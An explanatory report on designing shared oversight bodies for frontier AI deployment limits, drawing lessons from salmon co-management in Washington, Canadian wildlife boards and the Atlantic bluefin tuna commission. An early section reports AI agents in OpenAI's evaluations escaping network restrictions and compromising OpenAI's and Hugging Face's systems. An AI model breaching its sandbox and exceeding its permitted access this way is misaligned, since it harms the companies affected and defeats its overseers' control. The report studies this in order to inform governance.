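# Institutional designs for multi-party oversight bodies that set and revise limits on frontier AI deployment

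## What a shared oversight body decides, and what kind of thing it limits

A multi-party oversight body is an institution in which two or more developers or regulators jointly set limits on an activity, divide those limits among themselves, check compliance and revise the limits. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that run on them), the activity is deployment, which means releasing a model or letting people and other programs use it. A deployment limit is a binding or agreed restriction on that activity. It can govern whether a developer releases a model, who gets it, what the model may do without a person's approval, or how much customers may use it.

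Other fields have had such bodies for decades. Countries that fish for tuna meet to divide the catch. The governments that signed the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. American stockbrokers pay for an organisation that writes rules for them and fines them. AI has many proposals for such bodies but much less practical experience with them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review whose material runs to about 2023, counted forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies. It left open some of the questions that matter most once a body starts meeting, such as whether members should decide by consensus or simple majority, and what rules should govern changes to the body's mandate as the technology develops.

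Shared oversight became a practical question in 2026. Between May and July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts both events and says that companies build AI and make the decisions about it, while outsiders can ask, warn or publish but, at most laboratories, cannot stop anything. A laboratory that pauses by itself may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer, and this kind of problem is the usual reason for creating a shared body in any industry.

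### The four jobs

The work divides into setting a total limit, allocating it, monitoring it and revising it.

A total limit is the overall amount that members may take or use in a period, before it is divided among them. Fisheries managers call it the total allowable catch. To set one, the members need rules for who has a seat, what evidence counts, how they vote, and what happens if the vote fails. This last rule, the deadlock default, can matter as much as the voting rule. Either everything stops until the members agree, the old limit continues, or someone else decides. If the old limit continues, a member who prefers it only has to stall. If everything stops, the member who can best withstand a closed season has the stronger bargaining position. AI developers in those seats would face the same incentives. A company already selling its best model would have less reason to want last year's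 limit changed than a rival waiting to launch.

Allocation divides the total into quotas, one for each member. Members can base quotas on past use, which rewards whoever took the most before the rules existed, or make them equal, which ignores differences in size. Either way, they have to decide what a newcomer gets. In *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argues that users who see no fair and orderly way to share a resource have little motivation to help maintain it.

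Someone must then do the counting, and who that is, who pays them and what they may look at are separate questions. A bad answer to any one can spoil the others. Ostrom notes that some rules fail simply because nobody can check whether people follow them. Checking can be hard even from the inside. In the 2026 incident, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat that delay of about two months as worth measuring in its own right. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, so there is little reason to expect an outside inspector with partial access to be quicker.

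Members can reopen a limit on a fixed date, after an accident, or whenever a measurement crosses a threshold. They can also agree in advance on an adjustment rule, a formula that turns new measurements into a new limit without further bargaining. As one possible measurement for AI, Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that each laboratory publish how long a new generation of system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for what the checkers must finish before the next step begins. They caution that such a rule moves discretion into defining, measuring and verifying the trigger rather than removing it, and a company that does its own timing can start the clock late. The body itself can also undergo periodic performance reviews, in which assessors judge whether it is meeting its purpose. The assessors should preferably be outsiders, because members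 may be the last to notice if it is not.

### What an AI limit could count

A fisheries commission counts tonnes. An AI body would first have to choose its unit, and there are at least five candidates.

- A release gate depends on a tested capability. For example, a developer whose model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, in a test that the members agreed on beforehand, may not release it until specified safeguards work.
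- Access tiers give different users different versions. The public might get a model that declines advanced hacking requests, while vetted security firms get one that answers them.
- Permissions for autonomous action restrict what an agent may do without a person's approval. It might draft a payment but not send it, or run code only in a sandbox, which is a closed test environment.
- Volume of use is an amount in a period, such as a number of tasks per month or a number of agent copies running at once.
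- Computing power serves as a proxy for capability. A developer might need approval for any training run that uses more than a stated amount of computation.

Proposals mix these units. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each laboratory with the power to halt training runs above a compute threshold, releases of models above a capability level, and the operation of agents outside a sandbox. *International AI Institutions* reviews proposals that include one from the campaign group PauseAI for an agency that would approve training runs above a certain size as well as deployments, and one from Sam Altman of OpenAI and his co-authors for an authority that could restrict "degrees of deployment". That phrase could cover anything from access tiers to a cap on volume, and the choice matters because the body's four jobs work very differently depending on the unit.

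Only volume and computing power come in amounts that members can add up and divide, so only these can have a "total limit" and "quotas" in the usual sense. A release gate is a condition that five developers can all meet or all fail without affecting one another's share. The same is true of permissions, and mostly of access tiers. A body that works through conditions has little to allocate, so it avoids the disputes over allocation that are the most bitter part of fisheries politics. But monitoring is harder, because testing whether a model can do something dangerous is much more difficult than weighing fish.

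Computing power is an appealing thing to limit because an inspector can count chips and hours before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But it is only a proxy for the danger the body wants to limit. UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, reported on an economic model in which restricting computing resources did not always help. In some markets, especially those with few firms, extra resources improved safety because developers could spend more on safety alongside capability. The same researchers found that firms may sometimes support regulation, since constraints that bind everyone ease the pressure to cut corners. The finding on computing resources comes from a model of competing firms, so it is only a reason to be careful with the proxy, but it is evidence against assuming that less computation always means less risk.

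### Stocks that run down, and harms that may happen

Fish are the standard example of a common-pool resource, which Ostrom defines as a natural or man-made resource system large enough that keeping people out is costly though not impossible. She separates the system, which is a stock, from the units people take out of it, which are a flow. A fishing ground is a stock, and the tonnes landed each year are a flow. A renewable stock lasts as long as average withdrawals do not exceed its replenishment rate. Tension arises because users cannot share the units: "The fish harvested by one boat are not there for someone else."

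A weather forecast differs from a fishery because one farmer's use of it leaves just as much for the next. Economists call such things public goods. Ostrom notes that it is hard to keep people out of either a public good or a fishery, so people are tempted to benefit without contributing. Overuse, however, is a chronic danger only where one person's use subtracts from another's. Arguments about free-riding therefore apply to both kinds of good, but arguments about capping total use apply only to goods like fisheries.

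Deploying AI is unlike drawing on a shared resource such as a fish stock, because one developer's release does not use up a limited supply of safe releases. A release may, however, cause harm, quite possibly to people who never used the model. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) accordingly uses the public-goods framework, and adds that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers, who have the most power to make development safe. Free-riding is still a problem under this framework. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that a company benefits when its competitors improve their security but would rather not pay for the same improvements itself.

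The distinction between a stock and a harm is not perfectly clear. Ostrom's examples of resource units include the waste that a stream absorbs in a year, which is a harm limited by the stream's capacity to absorb it. Some AI harms could work like that. Software maintainers can fix only so many security holes in a month, and if people with AI tools find holes faster than that, the backlog grows much as pollution builds up in a river. For a steady load of this kind, a cap on total volume would limit a measurable quantity. Computer time is also subtractable (Ostrom lists the shared mainframe among her resource systems), although the people who propose compute limits for safety are not trying to conserve chips. Release gates and permissions mainly address rare and serious accidents, which resemble the use of a stock much less closely.

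### Why a fishery has a number to divide

The fishery calculation shows what a body gains when it governs a real stock. Let S be the weight of fish in the water, K the weight the waters would hold with no fishing, and r the rate at which a small population grows. In the simplest model, yearly growth is

rS(1 − S/K).

Growth is low when S is small, because there are few spawners, and when S is close to K, because the fish compete for food. It peaks halfway, at S = K/2, where it equals r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4. A fleet that catches exactly that much each year removes only the growth, so the stock stays at K/2. Fisheries scientists call this catch the maximum sustainable yield.

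A fish stock with a carrying capacity (K) of 100,000 tonnes and an intrinsic growth rate (r) of 0.4 a year grows fastest at 50,000 tonnes, when it adds 10,000 tonnes a year. The total annual limit is therefore 10,000 tonnes, and five fleets with equal quotas get 2,000 each. A tonne landed by one fleet has the same effect on the stock as a tonne landed by another. If one fleet cheats and lands 3,000 tonnes, the other four will resent it, but they can keep the total at 10,000 by landing 1,750 each.

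Even here the number is less reliable than it looks. Suppose a cold year cuts the stock to 40,000 tonnes. Growth falls to 9,600, the fleets still land 10,000, and the stock shrinks by 400, so next year's growth is lower again. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture, shows that under a fixed quota at the maximum, a stock that drops below K/2 keeps falling until it reaches zero. The lecture compares this with a rule that takes a constant fraction of the stock. With the numbers above, the fraction is one fifth. At 50,000 tonnes the fleets land the same 10,000, but at 40,000 they land only 8,000, so the stock gains 1,600 tonnes and recovers. When QuantEcon simulated both policies over a century with random good and bad years, the stocks under the proportional rule always recovered, while several of those under the fixed quota collapsed. The proportional rule is about the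 simplest kind of pre-agreed adjustment rule.

QuantEcon lists the Peruvian anchovy in the 1970s and the Newfoundland cod in 1992 among stocks that collapsed under management based on maximum yield. Lingcod off the US Pacific coast, by contrast, recovered. By 1993 the stock had fallen to about 27% of the level that supports the maximum catch. Managers declared it overfished in 1999 and cut catches sharply, and by 2004 it was back above that level, with some help from an unusually good year of young fish. FAO's *(Surplus) production, productivity, trophic level and density dependence* acknowledges that critics have widely faulted the growth equation as too simple. Even so, fishery managers could measure the stock and tell which way to adjust the catch. AI deployment has no obvious counterpart to K or r, so a body that wanted to cap total use would have to base the cap on something other than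 a natural quantity.

### Why one careless developer can outweigh four careful ones

Now replace the five fleets with five AI developers, each of which has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. Assume for the moment that the accidents are independent, so that trouble at one company makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all five get through the year is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times, or 90.4%. The chance of at least one serious accident is the remainder:

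1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6%.

Suppose four of the developers then make some sacrifices to halve their risk to 1%, while the fifth rushes and lets its own rise to 10%. The chance of at least one accident becomes 1 − (0.99^4 × 0.90), or 13.5%, which is higher than before even though four of the five companies reduced their risk.

Unlike the four fleets in the fishery, which could make up for the fifth by catching less, the four careful developers cannot offset the fifth developer's risk. Even if they cut their own risk to nothing, the fifth alone would keep the total at 10%, above the original 9.6%.

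These percentages are illustrative and do not estimate any real developer's risk. The calculation also treats all accidents as equally bad, which is unlikely to be true. It assumes that accidents are independent, which is doubtful because developers copy one another's methods and a flaw in a shared tool could affect several of them at once. Without that assumption the totals change, but the second group is still never safer than the first. The chance of at least one accident among five developers at 2% each is at most 10%, the sum of their individual risks, while the chance in a group with one developer at 10% is at least 10%.

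Cutting every developer's volume by the same percentage does not address this problem. If the body halves each developer's permitted use and risk falls in proportion, which is a generous assumption, the four careful companies drop to 0.5% each and the careless one to 5%, for a total risk of 6.9%. If the body instead leaves volume alone and brings the careless developer down to the 1% that the others already meet, the total is 4.9%.

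## Boards with equal sides: salmon in Washington State and wildlife in Canada

In Puget Sound, the arm of the Pacific that runs south past Seattle, the State of Washington and the Native American tribes with treaty fishing rights manage salmon together, and they must agree on the total catch limit before it can be divided. They have worked this way for half a century. The arrangement is close to a co-equal board, on which two sides hold equal seats or equal authority, so that neither can decide alone. Biologists can count salmon, so the two sides at least argue about something they can measure. Their talks still broke down in 2016, over who would catch the fish rather than how many to leave in the water.

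### A right to half the harvestable fish

In 1854 and 1855, Isaac Stevens, governor of Washington Territory, negotiated eleven treaties in less than a year, under which the region's tribes gave up vast areas of land. The tribes kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with all citizens of the territory". The treaties were in English, and the interpreter worked in Chinook Jargon, a trade language of about three hundred words. Some of the tribal representatives knew neither language. Conflict over what the fishing clause meant continued for more than a century.

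The federal government sued the state in 1970, for itself and on behalf of several tribes. Boldt (1974), in *United States v. Washington*, took the treaty phrase "in common with" to mean sharing the opportunity equally. Treaty fishermen could take up to 50% of the harvestable fish at the tribes' usual fishing places, and everyone else could take up to 50%. The harvestable fish are those left after setting aside the ones that must spawn and the ones tribal members need for ceremonies and food. For example, if 100,000 salmon return, 40,000 must spawn and the tribes need 2,000, each side may catch up to 29,000 of the remaining 58,000. The judge also counted fish that would have reached the tribes' fishing places if nobody within the state's jurisdiction had caught them on the way. Otherwise, boats in the outer waters could have reduced the tribes' share by fishing first.

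Under the ruling, the state could still restrict treaty fishing without the tribes' consent, but only if it proved that the restriction was reasonable and necessary to preserve a run of fish, and only if restricting other fishermen would not be enough. Boldt kept the case open so that either side could come back to him, because managers often cannot set the length of a season until the fish are swimming past.

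Very little changed in the months after the tribes won a right to half the catch in February 1974. *United States v. State of Washington* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, 1978), a compilation of Judge Boldt's later orders, puts the tribal catch through August at 89,402 salmon, against 3,628,513 for non-Indian commercial fishermen. The tribal share was 2.4% of the commercial total, or 2.0% with sport fishing included. On August 30 commercial gillnetters persuaded a state court to block a regulation that cut their fishing time, and in September Boldt had to forbid the state court to enforce its order. The Supreme Court later upheld the tribes' entitlement to as much as half, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Washington* (1980). That article summarizes a further ruling, which held that hatchery fish also count towards the share.

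### Two members and a chair without a vote

In October 1975 the court set up a Fisheries Advisory Board with two members, one chosen by the state and one by the tribes. Richard Whitney, the court's technical adviser, chaired the board but could not vote. Parties had to take disputes to the board before going to the judge, unless the delay would seriously harm the fish.

With only two voting members, the board could deadlock, so much of its usefulness probably lay in what happened after a disagreement. The technical adviser, who chaired the meetings, filed a report of each one, and any party could ask him to send the judge his own analysis and recommendations. A member who took an unreasonable position could therefore expect to defend it in court against the adviser's opinion.

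The state kept responsibility for emergency conservation closures. It had to give the affected tribes its proposed rule and supporting data at least 48 hours before the rule took effect, and to ask the board to convene. If any party wanted a meeting, the board had to hold it at least 24 hours before the rule took effect. The state could also go straight to the judge. An AI body might likewise want to let one side act quickly, provided it shows its evidence and faces a fast review, since members could hardly wait for consensus while a dangerous model was in use.

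### Counting the fish and settling the debts

The state and seventeen Puget Sound tribes later negotiated a fuller set of rules, which *Order Adopting Puget Sound Salmon Management Plan* (Craig, 1985) made binding. State and tribal staff jointly write the forecasts, the methods behind them and a measure of their reliability. Fish buyers file catch reports every day. Preseason forecasts had often been unreliable, so the plan calls for new estimates while a run is passing. After the season, the two sides write a joint audit, which must record any disagreement about the data.

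The plan defines equal access to information with unusual care. Every party must be able to see and use the information in the same form, at the same time and at a similar cost. The party that supplies information still owns it, and the others may not voluntarily share it without consent. AI developers would probably ask for a similar clause before sharing information with one another's inspectors.

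For each run, the plan sets a maximum harvest rate

H = (S − E)/S,

where S is the estimated number of fish in the run and E is the number that must escape the nets and spawn. The difficulty is that boats in open water catch several runs at once. The plan deals with this by applying the lowest rate among the runs that the parties have chosen to protect individually. Suppose that one run has 50,000 fish, of which 20,000 must spawn, and another has 10,000, of which 8,000 must spawn. The first could bear a harvest rate of 60% and the second only 20%. A fleet that meets both runs mixed together has to stay at 20% and catches 12,000 fish. If it could fish the runs separately, it could catch 32,000. One weak run can therefore cost everyone a great deal of fishing, which goes some way to explaining why a few weak runs can dominate the yearly talks.

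Craig's order also has a rule for repaying overcatch. A side that exceeds its share by more than 5% of the two shares combined owes the difference, and the other side does not have to file a claim. Each year the debtor repays either 15% of its own share for that year or 25% of the total debt, whichever is greater. Suppose non-treaty fishermen end a season 8,000 fish over, and their share the next year is 40,000. Fifteen per cent of the share is 6,000 and a quarter of the debt is 2,000, so they give up 6,000 fish that year and the other 2,000 later. Because the rule for adjusting shares is agreed in advance, the parties can open the next season without first settling who was at fault for the last one, although they can still dispute the size of the debt.

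### How the two sides set a season

The yearly negotiation is called North of Falcon, after Cape Falcon in Oregon, which marks the southern edge of the waters it covers. It begins with forecasts in late winter. The 2026 round opened with a public forecast meeting on February 27, according to The Daily World's *WDFW invites participation in salmon season-setting process* (2026). More than a dozen meetings follow over about two months. Fishing businesses, anglers and other members of the public attend some of them, but others, according to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *North of Falcon overview*, are government-to-government meetings between the state and the tribes.

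The two sides first settle their conservation objectives, which they present in March to the Pacific Fishery Management Council, the federal body that sets ocean fishing seasons. They then negotiate who will fish where, when, and with what gear, and produce a List of Agreed Fisheries. According to the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *The Salmon Fishing Current blog* (2025), this list records their agreement but is not itself a regulation, so the fishing rules still have to follow.

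In 1999 the federal government listed Puget Sound chinook, the largest of the salmon, as threatened under the Endangered Species Act, so any fishery that kills chinook by accident now also needs federal clearance. To get it, the state and the tribes write a plan that caps the share of each chinook stock that fishing may kill (the exploitation rate). *Puget Sound Salmon Fisheries Endangered Species Act Permit Review* (Adicks and Grossmann, 2016) describes how this works. The cap for one group of Skagit River chinook, for example, was 50%, with a much lower cap of 15% to 17% for certain fisheries, tied to a threshold for low numbers. The plan does not divide the catch. Each spring the state and the tribes negotiate a set of fisheries that must together stay under every cap.

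That arrangement separates the total limit from its allocation. The total is easier to agree on, because both sides want salmon to come back and both have biologists who can argue from the same data. In allocation, the two sides compete directly, since any fish that goes to a sport angler is one that a tribal fisherman cannot have.

### The spring of 2016

By early 2016, people on both sides were already discussing what would happen if the talks failed. In January the National Marine Fisheries Service (2016), which rules on the federal clearance, sent the state and the tribes a letter about this. The agency thought a dispute over conservation objectives was unlikely and one over allocation far more likely. It also explained that failure would affect the two sides differently.

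The fast route to clearance is a consultation between federal agencies, which is available only for activities that a federal agency funds or carries out. Tribal fishing qualifies because the Bureau of Indian Affairs funds the tribes' fisheries management. Non-tribal fishing qualifies only because a joint agreement allows the National Marine Fisheries Service to treat it as linked to the tribal fishery. Without an agreement, the state would probably have to use procedures that take longer than the fishing season. The tribes could still apply by themselves, though the agency warned that nobody had done this before and that approval might come too late.

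Western Outdoor Times' *Salmon Seasons Set For Ocean, CR* (2016) reported that managers expected about 256,000 coho, another species of salmon, to return to the Sound, around a third of the number predicted for the year before. The talks collapsed in April. In MyNorthwest's *Relations between Washington tribes, state and fishermen reach historic low point* (2016), Jim Unsworth, who ran the state's fish and wildlife department, said he had walked out because the tribes wanted sport fishermen to give up practically all coho fishing in the Sound. In the tribes' account, Northwest Treaty Tribes' *Tribes, State Unable to Reach Agreement on Puget Sound Fisheries*, the last day centred on a proposal by the Puyallup Tribe that met the federal guidance for three chinook populations and left some fishing for both sides. The tribes were also closing nearly all their own fishing aimed at coho.

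In an account carried by Saving Seafood (2016), the state's own salmon policy manager said that both the state and the tribes had offered packages that met the conservation objectives. The federal agency had correctly guessed in January where the trouble would lie.

The old clearance expired on April 30. From May 1, the Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife (2016) closed salmon fishing across the Sound's marine areas, including the year-round public piers, citing the lack of agreement. Two days later, the Bureau of Indian Affairs found that a six-day tribal harvest of up to 1,250 spring chinook would not violate the Endangered Species Act (The Daily Herald, *State and tribes agree on fishing season*, 2016). Tribal fishermen fished the rivers while sport fishermen did not.

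The two sides agreed on May 26. Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *Salmon seasons set for Puget Sound* (2016) lists the terms, which banned coho fishing in the Sound's marine areas except Hood Canal and closed several rivers and lakes to salmon fishing in September and October. Sport fishermen still got a summer chinook season, with quotas of 3,056 fish in one area and 1,395 in another where they could not keep chinook the previous year. Federal approval took until late June.

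### What each side could do without a deal

This deadlock default arose by accident from the way an endangered-species procedure fit with a funding arrangement. It turned an argument largely about coho into a closure for chinook as well, even though Puget Sound coho are not on the endangered list. But it also gave the two sides different prospects if they kept refusing to agree, and a simple bargaining model shows why that matters.

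Suppose a season is worth 100 points and two parties split equally whatever they gain by agreeing. If everything stops without a deal, both start from zero and the split is 50–50. If one party can collect 20 points by itself, agreement adds only 80, each party gets 40 of those, and the split becomes 60–40. If that party has only an even chance of getting its permit in time, its fallback is worth 10 points and the split is 55–45. If the old division, say 70–30, continues without a deal, agreement adds nothing and the split stays at 70–30.

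The tribes in 2016 were roughly in the position of the party with the uncertain permit. The outcome fits that comparison, since the state accepted coho terms close to those its director had rejected. But the low forecast might have produced the same closures under any default, and the tribes had also given up most of their own coho fishing. The size of the tribes' advantage is also unclear, since 1,250 fish is a small harvest and needed only a limited finding from a friendly agency. It is perhaps safest to conclude that the closure pushed both sides back to negotiations and put more pressure on the state, whose anglers were losing weeks of fishing.

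The 1985 plan has the opposite default for changes to its text. A party must propose a change by October 1, and unless everyone signs it or the court orders it by December 31, the existing plan continues for another year. This keeps rules in place for the fishery during a dispute, but it also let the text become outdated. By 2016, according to the National Marine Fisheries Service, the plan was still the foundation of co-management, but its schedule for exchanging information was no longer used and its dispute procedure was too slow for the modern season. In many cases, exploitation rates had replaced the fixed numbers of spawners the plan relied on.

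For decades the parties had worked around these problems by agreeing, so they stayed out of court and had no recent rulings to go by. When agreement failed, the agency could not say whether a judge would apply the old allocation units or the newer ones. Rules for AI models would probably go out of date in much less than thirty years, so an AI body that chose "the old limit continues" as its default would need a way to stop it from protecting rules that nobody follows any more.

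### Canadian boards: a minister above and a double majority within

The Nunavut Wildlife Management Board, in the Canadian Arctic, handles deadlock by leaving the final decision to a minister. Inuit and the Government of Canada created the board in their 1993 land-claim agreement. Inuit organisations appoint four members, the federal and territorial governments appoint four between them, and the federal cabinet appoints a chair from the board's own nominees.

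The board sets a total allowable harvest for a population of animals and sends its decision to the responsible minister, who can accept it or disallow it with written reasons. If the minister disallows it, the board reconsiders and makes a second decision, which the minister can accept, reject or vary. Under the agreement, neither the board nor the minister may restrict Inuit harvesting more than conservation, the agreed system of allocation, or public health and safety requires. Even with this limit, board members who expect the minister to agree with them have less reason to compromise with the other side.

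The board's own task can be hard, as with polar bears in western Hudson Bay. Hunters have reported more bears around their settlements, while scientific surveys have pointed to a decline. Both could be right, since hungry bears may come into settlements more often, but the board still has to set a hunting limit.

In Clayoquot Sound, on the west coast of Vancouver Island, the Central Region Board put the protection into its voting rule instead. British Columbia and the area's Nuu-chah-nulth First Nations set up the board in the 1990s, after mass protests against logging, and it lasted until 2009. Its members sought consensus first. If they could not reach it, a proposal needed a double majority, meaning a majority of the whole board and a majority of its First Nations members.

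On a hypothetical board of ten, with five members from each side, a proposal backed by all five provincial appointees and one First Nations member has six votes. That is enough under simple majority rule but not under the double majority, which requires at least three of the five First Nations votes. The province therefore could not win by persuading a single First Nations member to switch. The rule applied only to the board's votes, and the province kept its legal authority over logging.

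### Equal seats and other people's numbers

A common complaint about boards like these is that government departments employ the scientists and pay for the surveys, so the other side has equal votes but relies on the government's data. A vote on a harvest limit carries less influence if one party has already decided which animals to count and how.

Washington's arrangement partly addresses this problem. The tribes have their own biologists and a right to see the data on the same terms as the state. In 1976 the court ruled that a tribe's estimate of its catch on its own reservation would stand unless the state showed it to be significantly inaccurate, which put the burden of proof on the better-funded party. Federal funding for the tribes' fisheries management also helps, because it does not come from the government they are negotiating with. That funding also gave them their own route to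 a permit in 2016. The drawback is dependence on a third party. The National Marine Fisheries Service takes part in the discussions about conservation objectives, and the state and the tribes cannot fish until it approves their agreement.

The catch is another rough measure of influence. The tribes caught about 2% of the salmon in 1974, and the two sides now negotiate shares around the tribes' legal entitlement to half. Even so, the National Marine Fisheries Service believed that over the five years before 2016 the non-Indian catch had averaged more than 50% in at least two of the groups of chinook used for allocation. In 2015 it appeared to exceed half in three. This might mean that the state was still the stronger negotiator, or that the tribes had traded some chinook for something they wanted more, since the agency describes both sides as looking for flexibility that benefits each of them.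 The catch figures alone do not show which explanation is right.

The tribes' own complaint in 2016 was about the loss of salmon habitat, which equal authority over fishing does not address. Lorraine Loomis, who chaired the Northwest Indian Fisheries Commission, told Northwest Treaty Tribes that people were destroying habitat faster than anyone could restore it. She said the tribes had not caused that loss but had to share equally in the smaller catch.

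## Quotas, observers and outside review: Atlantic bluefin tuna

A judge can step in when Washington State and the tribes fail to agree, but no higher authority can do so for the countries that fish for Atlantic bluefin tuna. These countries meet every November in the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which governments created by a treaty signed in 1966. ICCAT aims to keep tuna stocks large enough to support the maximum sustainable yield.

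ICCAT manages Atlantic bluefin as two stocks: a small western one that breeds mainly in the Gulf of Mexico and a much larger eastern one that breeds in the Mediterranean. The eastern stock got into serious trouble.

### Members, quotas and the right to object

Forty-seven members attended the 2022 meeting, according to CCSBT (2023), the sister commission for southern bluefin tuna. The European Union sits as a single member. Each member has one vote and the treaty allows majority decisions, but in practice the members seek consensus. A committee of scientists, many of whom work for the members' own fisheries institutes, advises them on how much the fleets can safely catch. The members then set a total limit and divide it into national quotas, based largely on past catches.

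Each country decides how to divide its own quota. Norway holds about 0.95% of the eastern limit, or 461 tonnes for 2026, and may add some of its previously uncaught quota, for a total of 535 tonnes. Baird Maritime's *Norway increases Atlantic bluefin tuna fishing quota for 2026* reports that thirteen larger vessels share 440 tonnes of that total and up to forty small coastal boats share 40 tonnes. The rest goes to research, accidental catches and recreational fishing.

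Members have six months to object to a decision. If only a few object, the commission asks them to reconsider, but any that maintain their objection are exempt from the rule, while the rest stay bound. If a majority object, the rule lapses for every member. Turkey used this right in the 2010s, when it rejected its share of the eastern limit and set itself a larger one. If a member entitled to 3,000 tonnes of a 30,000-tonne limit objects and catches 6,000, the others must either let the total rise to 33,000 or cut their own catch by 11%.

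The right to object probably makes it easier for governments to join, since none has to commit in advance to limits it has not seen. Members also enforce the rules on their own boats. The European Union, for instance, amends its regulation to put new ICCAT decisions into EU law. An AI body of governments would probably start from similar terms, and one of companies might also have to let members opt out.

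### Advice, limit and catch in 2007

In the mid-2000s the eastern fishery was failing in two ways at once, as the figures for 2007 show.

| Eastern bluefin tuna, 2007 | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Catch the scientists had advised | about 15,000 or less |
| Limit the members adopted | 29,500 |
| Scientists' later estimate of the real catch | about 61,000 |

The last figure is the least certain. Countries reported far less, so the scientists counted the active boats and multiplied by the usual catch for each type of boat. Even if the estimate was 50% too high, the fleets still took about 41,000 tonnes, well over the limit.

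The members had set the limit at about twice the advice, and the fleets then caught about twice the limit. Fixing only one of these problems would still have left the catch at about double what the scientists thought the stock could bear. If the members had adopted the advised 15,000 tonnes and the fleets had overshot by the same proportion, the catch would have been about 31,000 tonnes. If the fleets had obeyed the actual limit, it would have been 29,500 tonnes.

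### Three outsiders and fifty working days

In November 2007 ICCAT's members ordered an independent review of its performance. They appointed Glenn Hurry, who ran Australia's fisheries authority and chaired the tuna commission for the western and central Pacific; Moritaka Hayashi, a Japanese professor of international law; and Jean-Jacques Maguire, a Canadian fisheries scientist. All three came from outside ICCAT but worked in or close to international fisheries management.

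According to ICCAT's notes on its reviews, the panel was to assess the treaty, the state of the stocks, data, compliance, decision-making and finances against criteria that the world's tuna commissions had developed together. The plan allowed fifty working days. The panel had no time to visit the members, so it asked for their views by letter. It also had to show a draft of its report to ICCAT's officers, which gave the people under review a chance to object before the final version went to the members.

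If the officers did argue, they did not soften the result much. The panel found ICCAT's basic structure sound and put most of the blame on members that ignored the scientists, sent in poor data and failed to control their own fleets. It said people widely regarded the members' management of eastern bluefin as "an international disgrace". It recommended suspending the fishery until members complied with the rules, closing the spawning grounds during the breeding season, and ending the carryover of unused quota into later years.

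The members had the report when they met in November 2008. The scientists were now advising a catch of 8,500 to 15,000 tonnes. The members set a limit of 22,000 tonnes for 2009 and kept the fishery open.

### Counting fish that nobody lands

A year later the members cut the quota much further, to 13,500 tonnes for 2010 and then to 12,900 for 2011. They also shortened the season for purse seiners, which encircle whole schools with a net and take most of the catch, and agreed to shrink the fleet.

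A lower limit would have meant little without a better count, and bluefin are unusually hard to count. Purse seiners often move the tuna alive into floating cages, so nobody weighs the catch on a quay. The boats then tow the cages slowly to farms, where workers fatten the fish for months. Because the fish weigh more at slaughter than they did at capture, a farm can hide illegal fish by attributing their weight to growth in the legal ones.

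The members dealt with this through several overlapping checks. A catch document follows each batch of fish from capture through the farm to the buyer, and officials must validate it along the way. Most of the fish is exported, much of it to Japan, so importing countries can refuse any batch without papers. Observers from a regional programme sail on the purse seiners and watch transfers at the farms, while national observers cover a share of the other boats. Cameras film the fish as they swim from net to cage, and later versions of the rules require stereoscopic cameras, which let inspectors estimate each fish's length and from that its weight.

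A country that exceeds its quota must make up the excess out of later quotas. French boats went far over in 2007, and France gave up part of its quota for several years afterwards. Puget Sound salmon management uses the same idea, but the rule only works on recorded catches. Before the catch documents were introduced, a country could avoid the reduction by not reporting the fish.

### Why the stock recovered

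The stock assessments of 2012 and 2014 found the eastern spawning stock growing, though the scientists were unsure how fast. In 2017 they concluded that overfishing had stopped and that the limit could rise in steps to 36,000 tonnes by 2020. The members accepted this advice. The scientists would not say how large the stock was compared with its target, because they could not tell how many young fish to expect. The new rules had also changed when and where boats fished, so catch rates before and after the cuts were hard to compare.

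Luck accounts for some of the recovery. An unusually large generation of bluefin hatched in 2003, before the review or any of the big cuts. Eastern bluefin start breeding at about four years old, so these fish were reaching maturity in 2007, when the fleets were catching the most. The members had just raised the minimum weight of fish that most boats could keep to 30 kilos, which helped protect the fish that hatched later.

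The recovery cannot be neatly divided between the rules and good breeding, because the effects of lighter fishing and good breeding multiply. In an invented example, an ordinary generation starts with 100,000 young tuna. If half survive each year under heavy fishing, 6,250 are left after four years, and if four fifths survive under light fishing, about 41,000 are left. A generation twice as large would leave 12,500 under heavy fishing and about 82,000 under light fishing. A good breeding year alone might therefore have done little for the stock if the fleets had gone on as before. This reasoning makes a fairly strong case for the rules, although nobody can observe what would have happened in the 2010s without them.

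Pressure also came from outside when Monaco proposed that the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) ban all international commercial trade in Atlantic bluefin. The ban would have stopped the Mediterranean fleets from selling to Japan. It would also have hurt the western fishery, even though western catches had been well below their limit for years, according to a paper for the 2010 CITES meeting. Members with better compliance records therefore had their own reason to press the eastern fleets.

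The proposal was defeated in March 2010 by 68 votes to 20, with 30 abstentions. ICCAT had made its deepest cut four months earlier, when its members could not be sure of the result. They had rejected a similar cut the year before, when they already had the review, so they seem to have responded more to the threat to trade than to the review. The threat cannot be the whole explanation, because the limit stayed low after it had passed.

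### A formula agreed before the measurements

By 2022 the catch limit had been 36,000 tonnes for three years, and the members wanted to stop bargaining over it. That November they adopted a pre-agreed rule for adjusting it, which ICCAT calls a management procedure. NOAA Fisheries (2023), the American agency, called the agreement historic. ICCAT says that North Atlantic albacore, another tuna, had been under a simpler version since 2017.

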